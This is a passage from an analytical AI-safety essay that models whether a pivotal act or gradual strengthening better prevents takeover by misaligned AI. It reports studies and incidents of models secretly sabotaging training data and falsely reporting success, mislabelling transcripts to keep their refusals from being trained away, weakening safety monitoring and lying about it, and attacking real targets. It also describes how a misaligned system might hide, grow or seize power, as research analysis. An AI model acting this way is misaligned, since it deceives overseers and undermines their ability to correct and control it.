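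Delaying to check the AI's alignment affects the two strategies differently. Suppose a developer knows only that its lead is equally likely to be any length from zero to twelve months. A pivotal act that takes four months has a 67% chance of finishing in time. Adding three months of checks lowers this to 42%. The checks are worthwhile only if they raise the chance that the AI is aligned by a factor of more than 1.6, for example from 50% to over 80%.

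Under gradual strengthening, the existing AI can keep repairing software while its developer delays the next one. The pause still lets rivals catch up, so assume that it raises v₀, the initial chance that a misaligned system wins, from 50% to 60%. The chance that no later system ever wins then falls from 73% to 69%. In this case, the checks are worth the delay if they raise b, the chance that this weaker AI is aligned, from 50% to a little over 53%. The numbers are invented, but the strategies differ because missing the deadline ruins the pivotal act and only reduces the advantage from gradual strengthening.

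IFP recommends extending the American lead so that the government has more time and leverage to manage automated AI research. That helps only if somebody uses the extra time for safety. If two American companies use it to race each other, the national lead grows but neither company has more time to check its systems.

### Short and long leads

The table gives the chance that no later misaligned system ever wins, with the other base-case values unchanged. If a and b are equal, a pivotal act must have a higher chance of working than this to be the better choice.

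| Lead | Hardening time of 2 years | Hardening time of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 14% |
| 2.5 months | 70% | 14% |
| 8 months | 75% | 15% |
| 2 years | 86% | 19% |

If the leader is ahead by about as much as OpenAI and Google were apart in May, it has roughly ten weeks to prepare a pivotal act, which leaves almost no time to check the AI. Gradual strengthening loses only a few percentage points compared with the base case, which assumes a six-month lead. A short lead is therefore a strong argument against planning on a pivotal act, unless the leader's AI accelerates so fast in private that even ten weeks puts it far ahead.

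A two-year lead makes a careful pivotal act possible, but it also gives defenders two years to prepare. If the hardening time is two years, the act needs more than an 86% chance of working to be the better choice. If the hardening time is ten years, gradual strengthening has a 19% chance of working even with this lead, so an act with a 25% chance would be better. A long lead therefore favors the pivotal act mainly when defenses improve slowly.

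## Whether other developers would repeat the alignment success

With rivals only months behind, the world soon depends on systems that the first developer did not build. The base case assumes, without any evidence, that each of these systems has a one-in-five chance, m, of being misaligned.

The value of m depends on four things: whether the first developer's method works on other systems, including stronger ones; whether other developers can afford it; whether they want to use it; and whether anyone can tell if it worked.

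Suppose the questions about transfer, cost and willingness each have a 90% chance of a favorable answer. All three are favorable in 73% of attempts, and the other 27% fail. If pre-release checks catch a quarter of these failures, m is about 0.2, as in the base case, and the chance that no later misaligned system ever wins is 73%. If the checks catch three quarters, m drops to about 0.07 and that chance rises to 90%. But a check helps only if the developer acts on the result, and a developer who never wanted to use the method may ignore it.

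### Why later systems might resemble the first

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so he expected most organizations to buy or license copies of the first one. Those that insisted on their own, such as a state that distrusts foreign AI, would copy a training method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. The first system would also help build its successors and tend to pass on its alignment. Hubinger expected more reckless developers to arrive eventually, but only after the leading systems were far more advanced than anything they could build.

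One commenter compared AI to fighter planes, saying that rival air forces fly similar aircraft because everyone soon retires a clearly inferior design. Another expected developers to use the same algorithms but very different data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular work. This commenter thought alignment would depend heavily on that data. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly determines which task it does, and doesn't change whether it is trying to do what people ask.

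That reply assumes that whoever does the fine-tuning wants to preserve the alignment. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on examples of complying with requests it used to refuse. The main danger is misuse, since a model that helps a criminal is still serving its principal. The extra training adds to m only if it damages the model's tendency to follow instructions, or if somebody deliberately uses it to make the model pursue a destructive goal.

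Copying an alignment method also protects other developers only while the method keeps working. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. It also lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A rival that copied the method would face the same risk, possibly with less understanding of why it had worked.

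### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra resources an aligned system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with the best unaligned system the developer could build instead. If the aligned system takes 20% more computing power to train, the tax is 20%. The tax can also be measured in time or usefulness. For example, when OpenAI (2025) tested how often models invent facts, Anthropic's Claude models made few false statements but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 refused far less and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. A developer that wants a model to admit ignorance may have to accept fewer answers.

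A tax paid in time also uses up the developer's lead. Published methods reduce the tax for followers, who can skip the failed experiments.

The alignment tax can be negative. Customers want an AI agent that follows instructions and admits when it has not finished a job, so every company that sells agents has a commercial reason to make them reliable. This is the best argument that later developers will want alignment, but it covers only the faults that customers notice. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an imaginary AI that understands how its developers train it. While people are in control, this AI earns the most reward by always appearing safe, so it would satisfy customers too, whatever it would do later.

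In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano predicted that AI companies would put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked. If the danger looked significant but subtle, he expected concern about it to delay development by three to six months. His opponent, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, expected companies to put 1–5% of their investment into alignment. He also doubted that funders could tell useful alignment work from useless work, or from spending meant to protect a company's image.

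Carelessness among developers raises m, but hostility need not. A government that wants AI for conquest still wants the AI to obey it, so it has as much reason as anyone to accept the alignment tax.

### Twenty attempts

Even a good alignment method fails sometimes, and many developers will use it. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

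Shared methods change this result. Suppose there is a 4% chance that everyone's method has the same fatal flaw, and that otherwise each attempt fails independently about 1% of the time. Each attempt still has a 5% chance of failing, but the chance of at least one failure among the 20 falls to 22%. However, the chance that all 20 systems are misaligned rises to 4%, from practically zero if the failures were independent.

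| Source of the 5% risk | At least one of 20 fails | All 20 fail | At least one of the other 19 fails, if the first is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely independent | 64% | Practically never | 62% |
| Mostly a shared flaw | 22% | 4% | 18% |
| Entirely a shared flaw | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Every row has an average of one misaligned system. The last column matters most because both strategies begin with an aligned system. A first success is strong evidence that other developers' systems are aligned too if they all share their methods, since it rules out the shared flaw, but it is almost no evidence if they work independently.

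But the first developer has to be right that its system is aligned. If the system only appears aligned, copying it spreads the flaw to every developer, and there are no aligned incumbents to resist misaligned AI or carry out a pivotal act. Hubinger worried that such systems could also coordinate easily and all turn on people at once, with no earlier failure as a warning. One critic thought weaker deceptive systems would probably give themselves away first, since they might be able to deceive before they could hide it.

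Failures can also coincide for mundane reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Bad behavior can also spread between agents, which would make failures coincide even if the agents' developers used different methods.

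### What tests across developers have found

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI designed its tests of scheming with the safety organization Apollo Research. It put an AI agent in 13 situations with conflicting goals and ran each one 100 times. In one, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI counted harmful actions and lies about them.

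OpenAI found "almost no difference between providers". Its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. Differences within each company were larger, with one reasoning model near the top and another near the bottom. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported a similar result from Anthropic's half of the tests. No model appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 was the most robust, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including drug synthesis.

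This mildly supports homogeneity, though the two companies hire from the same pool of researchers and read each other's papers. OpenAI had also built most of the scenarios by searching for failures in its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed faults specific to Claude.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) made a wider comparison, of models from six developers including China's DeepSeek and Moonshot, and found larger differences. In one simulation, the AI is a research agent on a project that will remove part of a model's ability to describe its own inner states. The agent has already objected to the project without success. In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the project's data with zeros so that the training run would appear to succeed while changing nothing. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only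 when the project leader asked direct questions.

In a second simulation, the founder of a failing startup asks the AI to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorized interference | Tampering with company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 | 10 | 17 |
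| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Someone trying to estimate m could easily misread the last column. An AI that falsifies records on its user's orders is doing what that user intends, even if it breaks its developer's rules. Sabotage is the kind of misalignment that matters here, and on that measure the two Chinese models were much closer to Claude and GPT-5.5 than Gemini was. Google's models also differed from one another, since Gemini 3.5 Flash never secretly sabotaged the project.

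Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking. They searched for scenarios that produced failures, mostly by experimenting on a few of the models, so a low count for another model may only mean that they did not find the scenarios in which it fails. The samples are also small, so a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate as high as 16%.

Still, models with broadly similar designs behaved very differently, which suggests that similar algorithms do not guarantee similar alignment. A third experiment found a failure mostly in Claude models. The researchers asked AI judges to label 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use the correct label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases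 and Opus 4.8 in 74%. When told instead that the wrong label would train the refusals away, they made errors in only 17% and 3% of cases. In the first condition, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 had error rates between 1% and 14%.

The transcripts involved values that Claude models seem to care about, so other models might fail on other subjects. But a developer that uses one Claude model to check another may miss the same errors Claude does. Stricter instructions and permission to decline each reduced the errors considerably, but neither eliminated them. Adding a judge from another company's model family is an easy precaution.

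Models from other developers also reason about their own training. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without prompting, how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also keep further training from correcting bad goals.

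### Incidents outside the simulations

The objection that a scenario is artificial does not apply to real incidents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Later in October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

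Anthropic's models have a similar record. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) described it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody came to harm in any of the runs.

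These counts cannot show which company has the better-aligned models, because they depend on how hard each company looks and how much it publishes. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four cybersecurity incidents. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Two leading developers have failed in similar ways despite having large safety teams. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July exercise and found the same problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers may therefore repeat the failures as well as the successes.

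### When a model suspects a test

In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine an AI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. If one developer can reduce a failure twelvefold in a few months, others might do the same.

The improvement means less if the newer model behaved well because it suspected a test. AISI also examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In one set of tests, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

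If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior in such situations is below 0.3%. But if it considered the possibility of a test in 960 of those runs, and might have behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 are informative, and the limit rises to about 7%. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure it isn't being tested could get a perfect score and still be dangerous.

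That is an upper bound on the damage, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway. The 96% also comes from different tests than the 3.1%, so we cannot conclude from these figures that awareness caused the improvement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure, in which investigators use tools that read a model's internal states and judge whether awareness of a test shaped an actual choice. They judged that it had in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 had used outside passwords or files in only 3.3% of the sandbox scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, which suggests that awareness does not explain the whole improvement.

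Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, as cheema points out. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, which both investigated the July incident, disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test.

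Models that suspect a test do not always behave better. Mythos 5 used its belief that its targets were simulated as an excuse to attack them. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the research project most often and also mentioned a possible test most often. It sabotaged the project secretly in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behavior under the same suspicion is weaker evidence, because a misaligned model has a reason to fake it.

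Other developers face the same difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often recognize a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. A model with this ability can also do more planning without writing it down.

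AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that "alignment is not solved" and that oversight is therefore more important. Developers also increasingly rely on AI to check their models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI each used a model to help debug the systems that tested it, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity to interfere with its own testing.

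### Careful and careless developers

Nobody can convert these results into a value for m, because the researchers went looking for failures and because current failures are much milder than an attempt to take over the world. The range of plausible values is therefore wide. With the other base-case values unchanged, the chance that no later misaligned system ever wins is 93% if m is 0.05 and 46% if m is 0.5.

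The average also doesn't show which developers cause most of the danger. Suppose three quarters of later attempts come from careful developers, who fail 5% of the time, and one quarter from careless ones, who fail 65% of the time. The average is again 20%, but the careless developers produce about four fifths of the misaligned systems. If the careful developers never failed, the chance that no misaligned system ever wins would rise only from 73% to 78%. Halving the careless developers' failure rate would raise it to 83%, assuming their systems are as powerful as the careful developers'. A front-runner might therefore reduce the danger more by sharing its alignment methods with careless rivals than by perfecting them for its own use, provided that sharing them did not also help those rivals build stronger AI.

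## Whether later misaligned systems would be weaker than aligned incumbents

A careless developer's failure does less harm if the resulting system cannot beat the aligned ones already in use. The base case sets v₀, the initial chance that a misaligned system wins, at 0.5. A better estimate would account for what resources the system starts with, how fast it can add to them, and how soon anyone notices.

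### The incumbents' head start

Suppose aligned AI has been in wide use for two years when a misaligned system appears. The people and organizations that the aligned systems work for own most of the advanced chips and earn enough to buy more. They can also call on banks, courts and the police. The misaligned system has only what its developer gave it and what it can earn or steal.

A later misaligned system also arrives after others have taken the easy opportunities. For an AI trying to grow, these are well-paid work that no other AI is doing yet, mispriced assets, badly guarded computers, and people who have never dealt with a persuasive machine. Christiano called taking these opportunities "consuming free energy", after the physics term for the part of a system's energy that can do work.

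Suppose a chip costs $30,000, and an AI running on it earns $300 a day after expenses because it competes mainly with human freelancers. The chip pays for itself in 100 days, and an AI that spent all its profits on more chips would grow 38-fold in a year. But if millions of aligned AIs sell the same work, the price drops. If the AI then earns only $15 a day, the chip takes five and a half years to pay for itself, and the AI grows by only 20% a year, the same rate as everyone else.

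Competition of this kind uses up only the opportunities that law-abiding AIs are willing to take. An honest AI doesn't empty other people's bank accounts, so that money stays available to a dishonest one until somebody improves the bank's security. This may be a good reason to doubt, as Carlsmith does, that economic competition is the best focus for safety efforts. Companies will compete for legal profits without encouragement, but perhaps nobody will pay to secure a small hospital's computers.

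Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that weaker AI will transform research before very powerful AI arrives. If he is right, and we survive the earlier systems, a very powerful newcomer will also face a world much better equipped than today's.

### Copying the rival's strategy

A head start is not enough if the misaligned system can grow faster. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered a reason to think it can't. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI can use an equivalent one to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

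The name comes from a proof about certain symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* applies the idea to a world where humanity has accidentally given an AI system 10% of its power. The remaining 90% could be split among nine groups, each as powerful as the AI. If every group copies what the AI does, each should do about as well as the AI on average, and humanity should keep its 90%.

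If one contender eventually takes everything, by the same symmetry each of the ten has a 10% chance of being the winner. Humanity wins 90% of the time, and v₀ is 0.1. So if the assumption holds, v₀ is roughly the misaligned system's share of the world's resources. It could be lower, because the nine groups could join forces against the AI.

### Where copying fails

Christiano thought the assumption was a plausible default and discussed ways it could fail. The most basic is that alignment may be hard. If people can align only weaker systems, or incur a large alignment tax, they will be copying the misaligned AI's strategy with worse systems of their own.

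Even with equally good tools, aligned incumbents may not understand the strategy they are supposed to copy. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this to a hedge fund whose competitor keeps its methods secret. It also describes a case in which people understand a strategy but can't carry it out. A human Go player, for example, may know that the program AlphaGo searches through a huge number of possible moves but can't do the same in their head. More detailed knowledge helps with both problems. A fund that obtained its competitor's code and data could use them even if it couldn't write such a program itself. Research into how AI systems reach their decisions could give people such knowledge of a misaligned AI.

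People also have bodies, which makes them vulnerable to a plague. A misaligned AI might gain power if everyone died, whereas humanity would not, so the AI could threaten to release one and people could not make an equivalent threat against it. This is one of the most serious failures for the present dispute because it doesn't depend on centuries of slow growth.

Christiano also considered that people may care less about the distant future than a misaligned AI does. He thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage, but not a permanently higher growth rate. People could also make mistakes, such as handing their resources to an AI that only seemed trustworthy.

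Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, added several disadvantages of having good values. Someone who refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies, and someone who stops to ask whether a strategy is cruel may lose to someone who doesn't. His most extreme example was a "locust-like" AI that only wants to grow. It might burn all of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% faster, and nobody who wanted the galaxy for something else would copy that strategy. He concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways".

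Carlsmith was mainly discussing the very long term, and wasting a few galaxies would not affect who controls the world in 2030. But his remedy is relevant now. He suggested that people may have to prevent such competitors from arising, or stop them before they grow too large, and he found the amount of control this requires frightening. This remedy is closer to the purpose of a pivotal act than to Christiano's picture of many aligned systems out-competing a bad one.

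### Byrnes's asymmetries

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responded to the objection that good AGIs can stop bad ones in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022). His first reply was that there may be no good ones for a while, if nobody has learned to control an AGI's motives. That is a real possibility, but both strategies in this dispute start from an aligned system.

His second reply applies even when aligned systems exist. A misaligned AI can steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics, blackouts and famines. It also doesn't have to coordinate many human actors with different beliefs and goals, while the incumbents may need several companies and governments to agree before they can respond.

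The incumbents also need permission. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an aligned AI acts for people and organizations that have to obey the law. If it broke into foreign computers to remove a hostile AI, its owners could be liable, and the public might turn against them. The article suggests that in an extreme case the backlash could be so strong that the AI couldn't act even slightly outside the law without taking over the world. An owner who isn't sure that an AI is aligned also has good reason not to give it control of a power grid, even to defend the grid.

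Byrnes argued that even if humanity is still far stronger in total, this helps only if people know they are in a fight. In a 2024 revision he gave two examples. Stalin could not have beaten all other Russians in an open battle, but he gained control of them. Cortés was outnumbered 5,000 to 1 when he landed in Yucatán, but came to dominate the region.

Both men also relied heavily on other people. Stalin rose through an office in the ruling party, and Cortés had thousands of indigenous allies. If a misaligned AI needs human helpers too, it has a coalition to hold together after all, and any member could expose it. The comparison with Stalin is still worrying, because he rose inside an institution that trusted him with power.

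Openness gives the incumbents advantages over an outlaw. They can sign contracts, borrow money, order chips in bulk and hire experts under their own names. When one company finds a new kind of attack, it can warn the others. Most defensive work is also legal. A company can repair its own software, a bank can freeze a suspicious account, and the police can get a warrant to seize a server. The law hinders defenders more when they have to act quickly in another country.

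A misaligned AI that wants to survive also has to limit the destruction it causes. Byrnes accepted that an AGI would at first depend on human civilization for electricity and new chips, so wiping out humanity then would destroy the AI too. He expected this dependence to last years rather than decades, and thought the AI might permanently secure its position in the meantime.

### The growth race

Suppose the incumbents start with K times the misaligned system's resources, and the system's continuously compounded growth rate is higher than theirs by g a year. After t years, the incumbents have K × exp(−g × t) times the system's resources. The system catches up when this multiple reaches 1, after ln(K)/g years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

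If K is 1,000, ln(K) is about 6.9. A system with g = 1.0 grows 2.7-fold relative to the incumbents each year and overtakes them after about 6.9 years. A system that grows no faster than the incumbents never overtakes them.

| Incumbents' initial advantage | g = 0.2 | g = 1.0 | g = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 69 years | 13.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 to 1 | 35 years | 6.9 years | 1.4 years |
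| 4 to 1 | 6.9 years | 1.4 years | 3 months |

A large head start helps the incumbents less than it might seem. Making them another thousand times richer only doubles the time the rival needs to catch up, from 6.9 to 13.8 years. Making the rival's growth advantage five times larger cuts the catch-up time by four fifths.

But a smaller system catches up only if its growth advantage lasts long enough. Suppose a system spreads through badly protected computers, and its growth rate exceeds the incumbents' by 10 a year for six months, until it runs out of easy targets. Its size relative to theirs increases by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. If it started with a thousandth of the incumbents' resources, they would still have nearly seven times as much as it does. To catch up from there, it would need a new source of faster growth.

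A small system with a well-chosen attack might win before it catches up with the incumbents, or they might stop it long before then. If they notice it when it has a hundredth of their resources, they have 4.6 years before it catches up at g = 1.0, but less than five months at g = 12.

### What could make a small, hidden system grow faster

An AI could gain a small advantage by saving more. Suppose everyone earns returns of 50% a year, continuously compounded, but the incumbents spend two fifths of their returns instead of reinvesting them. The difference in growth rates, g, is then 0.2, and a system that reinvests everything needs about 35 years to overcome a thousandfold disadvantage. That is too slow to matter much here, and the system would need a larger advantage to threaten the incumbents within a few years.

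The most obvious way for a misaligned AI to get computing power is to steal it by copying itself onto computers it hasn't paid for. Byrnes noted that it can also earn money, win people's trust and rent servers. But most computers can't run a powerful model. If a model's weights take up five terabytes, it needs at least eight servers with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips each just to hold them. These servers are expensive, and their owners usually want to use them or rent them out, so they have a good reason to look for intruders. A smaller model could hide on home computers, but it would be weaker than the best models looking for it. It could still do a great deal of harm to organizations that don't use those models.

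Hiding also slows growth. The more work a hidden AI does, the more traces it leaves, and it has to pay intermediaries for things a legal company can order directly. If it keeps its operations small to avoid attention, it gives up some of the growth that would make it dangerous.

A later misaligned system could make up for these disadvantages if it secretly discovered a much better way to train AI and used it only for itself. But with a thousandth of the incumbents' chips it can test far fewer ideas, and the incumbents are searching too. If it is good enough at hacking, it could instead steal their discoveries or their newest weights, so strategy stealing can help the misaligned system as well as the incumbents. Theft would keep it close to the incumbents, but it would need some further advantage to pass them.

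The incumbents could also agree to pause AI development because it has become too dangerous, while a system outside the agreement continues. However, a world that can enforce a pause can probably also make chips harder for a hidden AI to get. The 64 chips in the example are four times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, although the AI could try to spread them over several sites.

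A misaligned system may not have time to grow slowly. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or delete it has a reason to gamble on an unlikely takeover. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. An AI might also overestimate its chances, or have a goal that requires much less than the whole world. Some early attempts would then come from systems too weak to win, which lowers the average v₀ but doesn't make a more patient system less dangerous.

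### When the misaligned system is the incumbents' own successor

The misaligned system could also be the next model that an incumbent developer trains, rather than an outsider as assumed so far. The developer would then give it the chips, money and customers that were supposed to protect everyone from it. It would not need to escape or hide a server, and much of its growth would look like the company's success.

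The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't protect the incumbents from this, because it only helps people keep the share they already have. In his list of agreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano says that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future.

Some of OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's safety monitoring, and a misaligned successor could do so deliberately to avoid detection.

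A misaligned successor might not inherit everything, for two reasons. First, the developer could give it new permissions slowly and leave its predecessor in charge of the most important controls. The older model would be weaker, but it could check the successor's work and raise an alarm. Second, resources are divided among companies. If five developers have equal shares and one of their successors is misaligned, that system starts with a fifth of the total. The other four companies together have four times as much to use against it, provided their own systems do not share its flaw. At g = 1.0, it would still catch up with them in only 1.4 years.

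### How each answer moves v₀

The table shows what happens if every later attempt belongs to one type. The first two rows set v₀ equal to the system's initial share of resources. In the third row, Byrnes's asymmetries double the system's chances. The value for the successor is a guess. Everything else is as in the base case.

| Misaligned system | v₀ | Chance that no later system ever wins |
|---|---|---|
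| Escaped system with 0.1% of resources | 0.001 | Over 99.9% |
| Rival developer's system with 20% of resources | 0.2 | 88% |
| The same, with Byrnes's asymmetries | 0.4 | 78% |
| Incumbents' successor with most of the resources | 0.9 | 57% |

Real attempts would be a mixture of outsiders and incumbents' successors. Suppose that each year there is one of each, with v₀ = 0.1 for the outsider and 0.9 for the successor. The average is 0.5, so the chance that no later system ever wins is again 73%. Reducing the outsider's v₀ to zero would raise this chance only to 76%, while halving the successor's would raise it to 84%. In this mixture, incumbents who want to lower v₀ should put more effort into controlling their next model than into hunting for small systems on the internet.

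A six-month lead over other developers doesn't protect the aligned systems from a successor that their own developer trains during that time. If the danger from successors starts immediately, the chance that no misaligned system ever wins drops from 73% to 68%.

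## Whether attack beats defense

Aligned incumbents with a thousand times as many chips as a misaligned newcomer could still lose if an attack that takes few resources can do damage they lack the resources to prevent. The offense-defense balance describes whether attackers or defenders tend to win when the two sides have equal resources and skill. It affects v₀, the initial chance that a misaligned system wins, and H, the time defenses take to improve.

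### What the balance measures

Theorists of war usually express the balance between attack and defense as a ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with that of the defender's deployed forces. If an invader must spend $3 billion to overcome defenses that cost $1 billion, the ratio is 3 to 1, and defense has the advantage.

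The balance between attack and defense depends on the weapons and on what the attacker wants. Stealing a few files from a company is much easier than permanently disabling all of its computers, so the attacker can have the advantage in the first case and the defender in the second. In this dispute, the attacker's goal is irreversible control of the world.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio also changes with the amount both sides spend. If a country builds a wall along half its border, an invader can go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. France left such a gap before the Second World War by not extending the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders might have done notably better against the German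 invasion if both sides had had twice the resources.

### How more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Their example from computer security concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix them do not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defenders find D at random. The defenders fix every flaw they find, so the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws on average.

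| Flaws the defenders find, out of 100 | Usable flaws for an attacker making equal effort | Usable flaws for an attacker making twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later, the defenders have found so many that few are left for the attacker. AI that makes flaws easier to find has the same effect as more effort on both sides. In this model, it helps an attacker equal to the defenders until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. They expect it wherever defenders can eventually cover every route of attack and will win at any route they have fully covered.

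The last column applies to a misaligned AI that is better at hacking than its opponents. Its advantage almost disappears once the defenders have found 90 of the flaws, but ten usable flaws may still be plenty. If one is enough to break in, the average number is misleading, because when each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has a 99% chance of having found the one the defenders missed. Defenders then have to find practically every flaw, or arrange their systems so that a single flaw is not enough.

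Two other assumptions of the model are that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. In practice, programmers keep writing new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. But attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defenders. This overlap helps less against a misaligned system that notices flaws other AI systems overlook.

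### Bostrom's case for prevention

In some domains, defense might never beat attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret forever or removed all the materials, and among billions of people, some would have used it.

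His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems of global coordination, especially where national security is involved.
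- People and states have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He also considers dangers other than easy mass destruction. States might gain a strong incentive to strike first, millions of people might each do a little harm that together causes a catastrophe, or a technology might carry a hidden risk. In another of his examples, physicists in 1945 find a 1% chance that a nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere, and the project's leaders may go ahead anyway because they fear a German bomb. Companies racing to build AI they cannot fully check are in a similar position.

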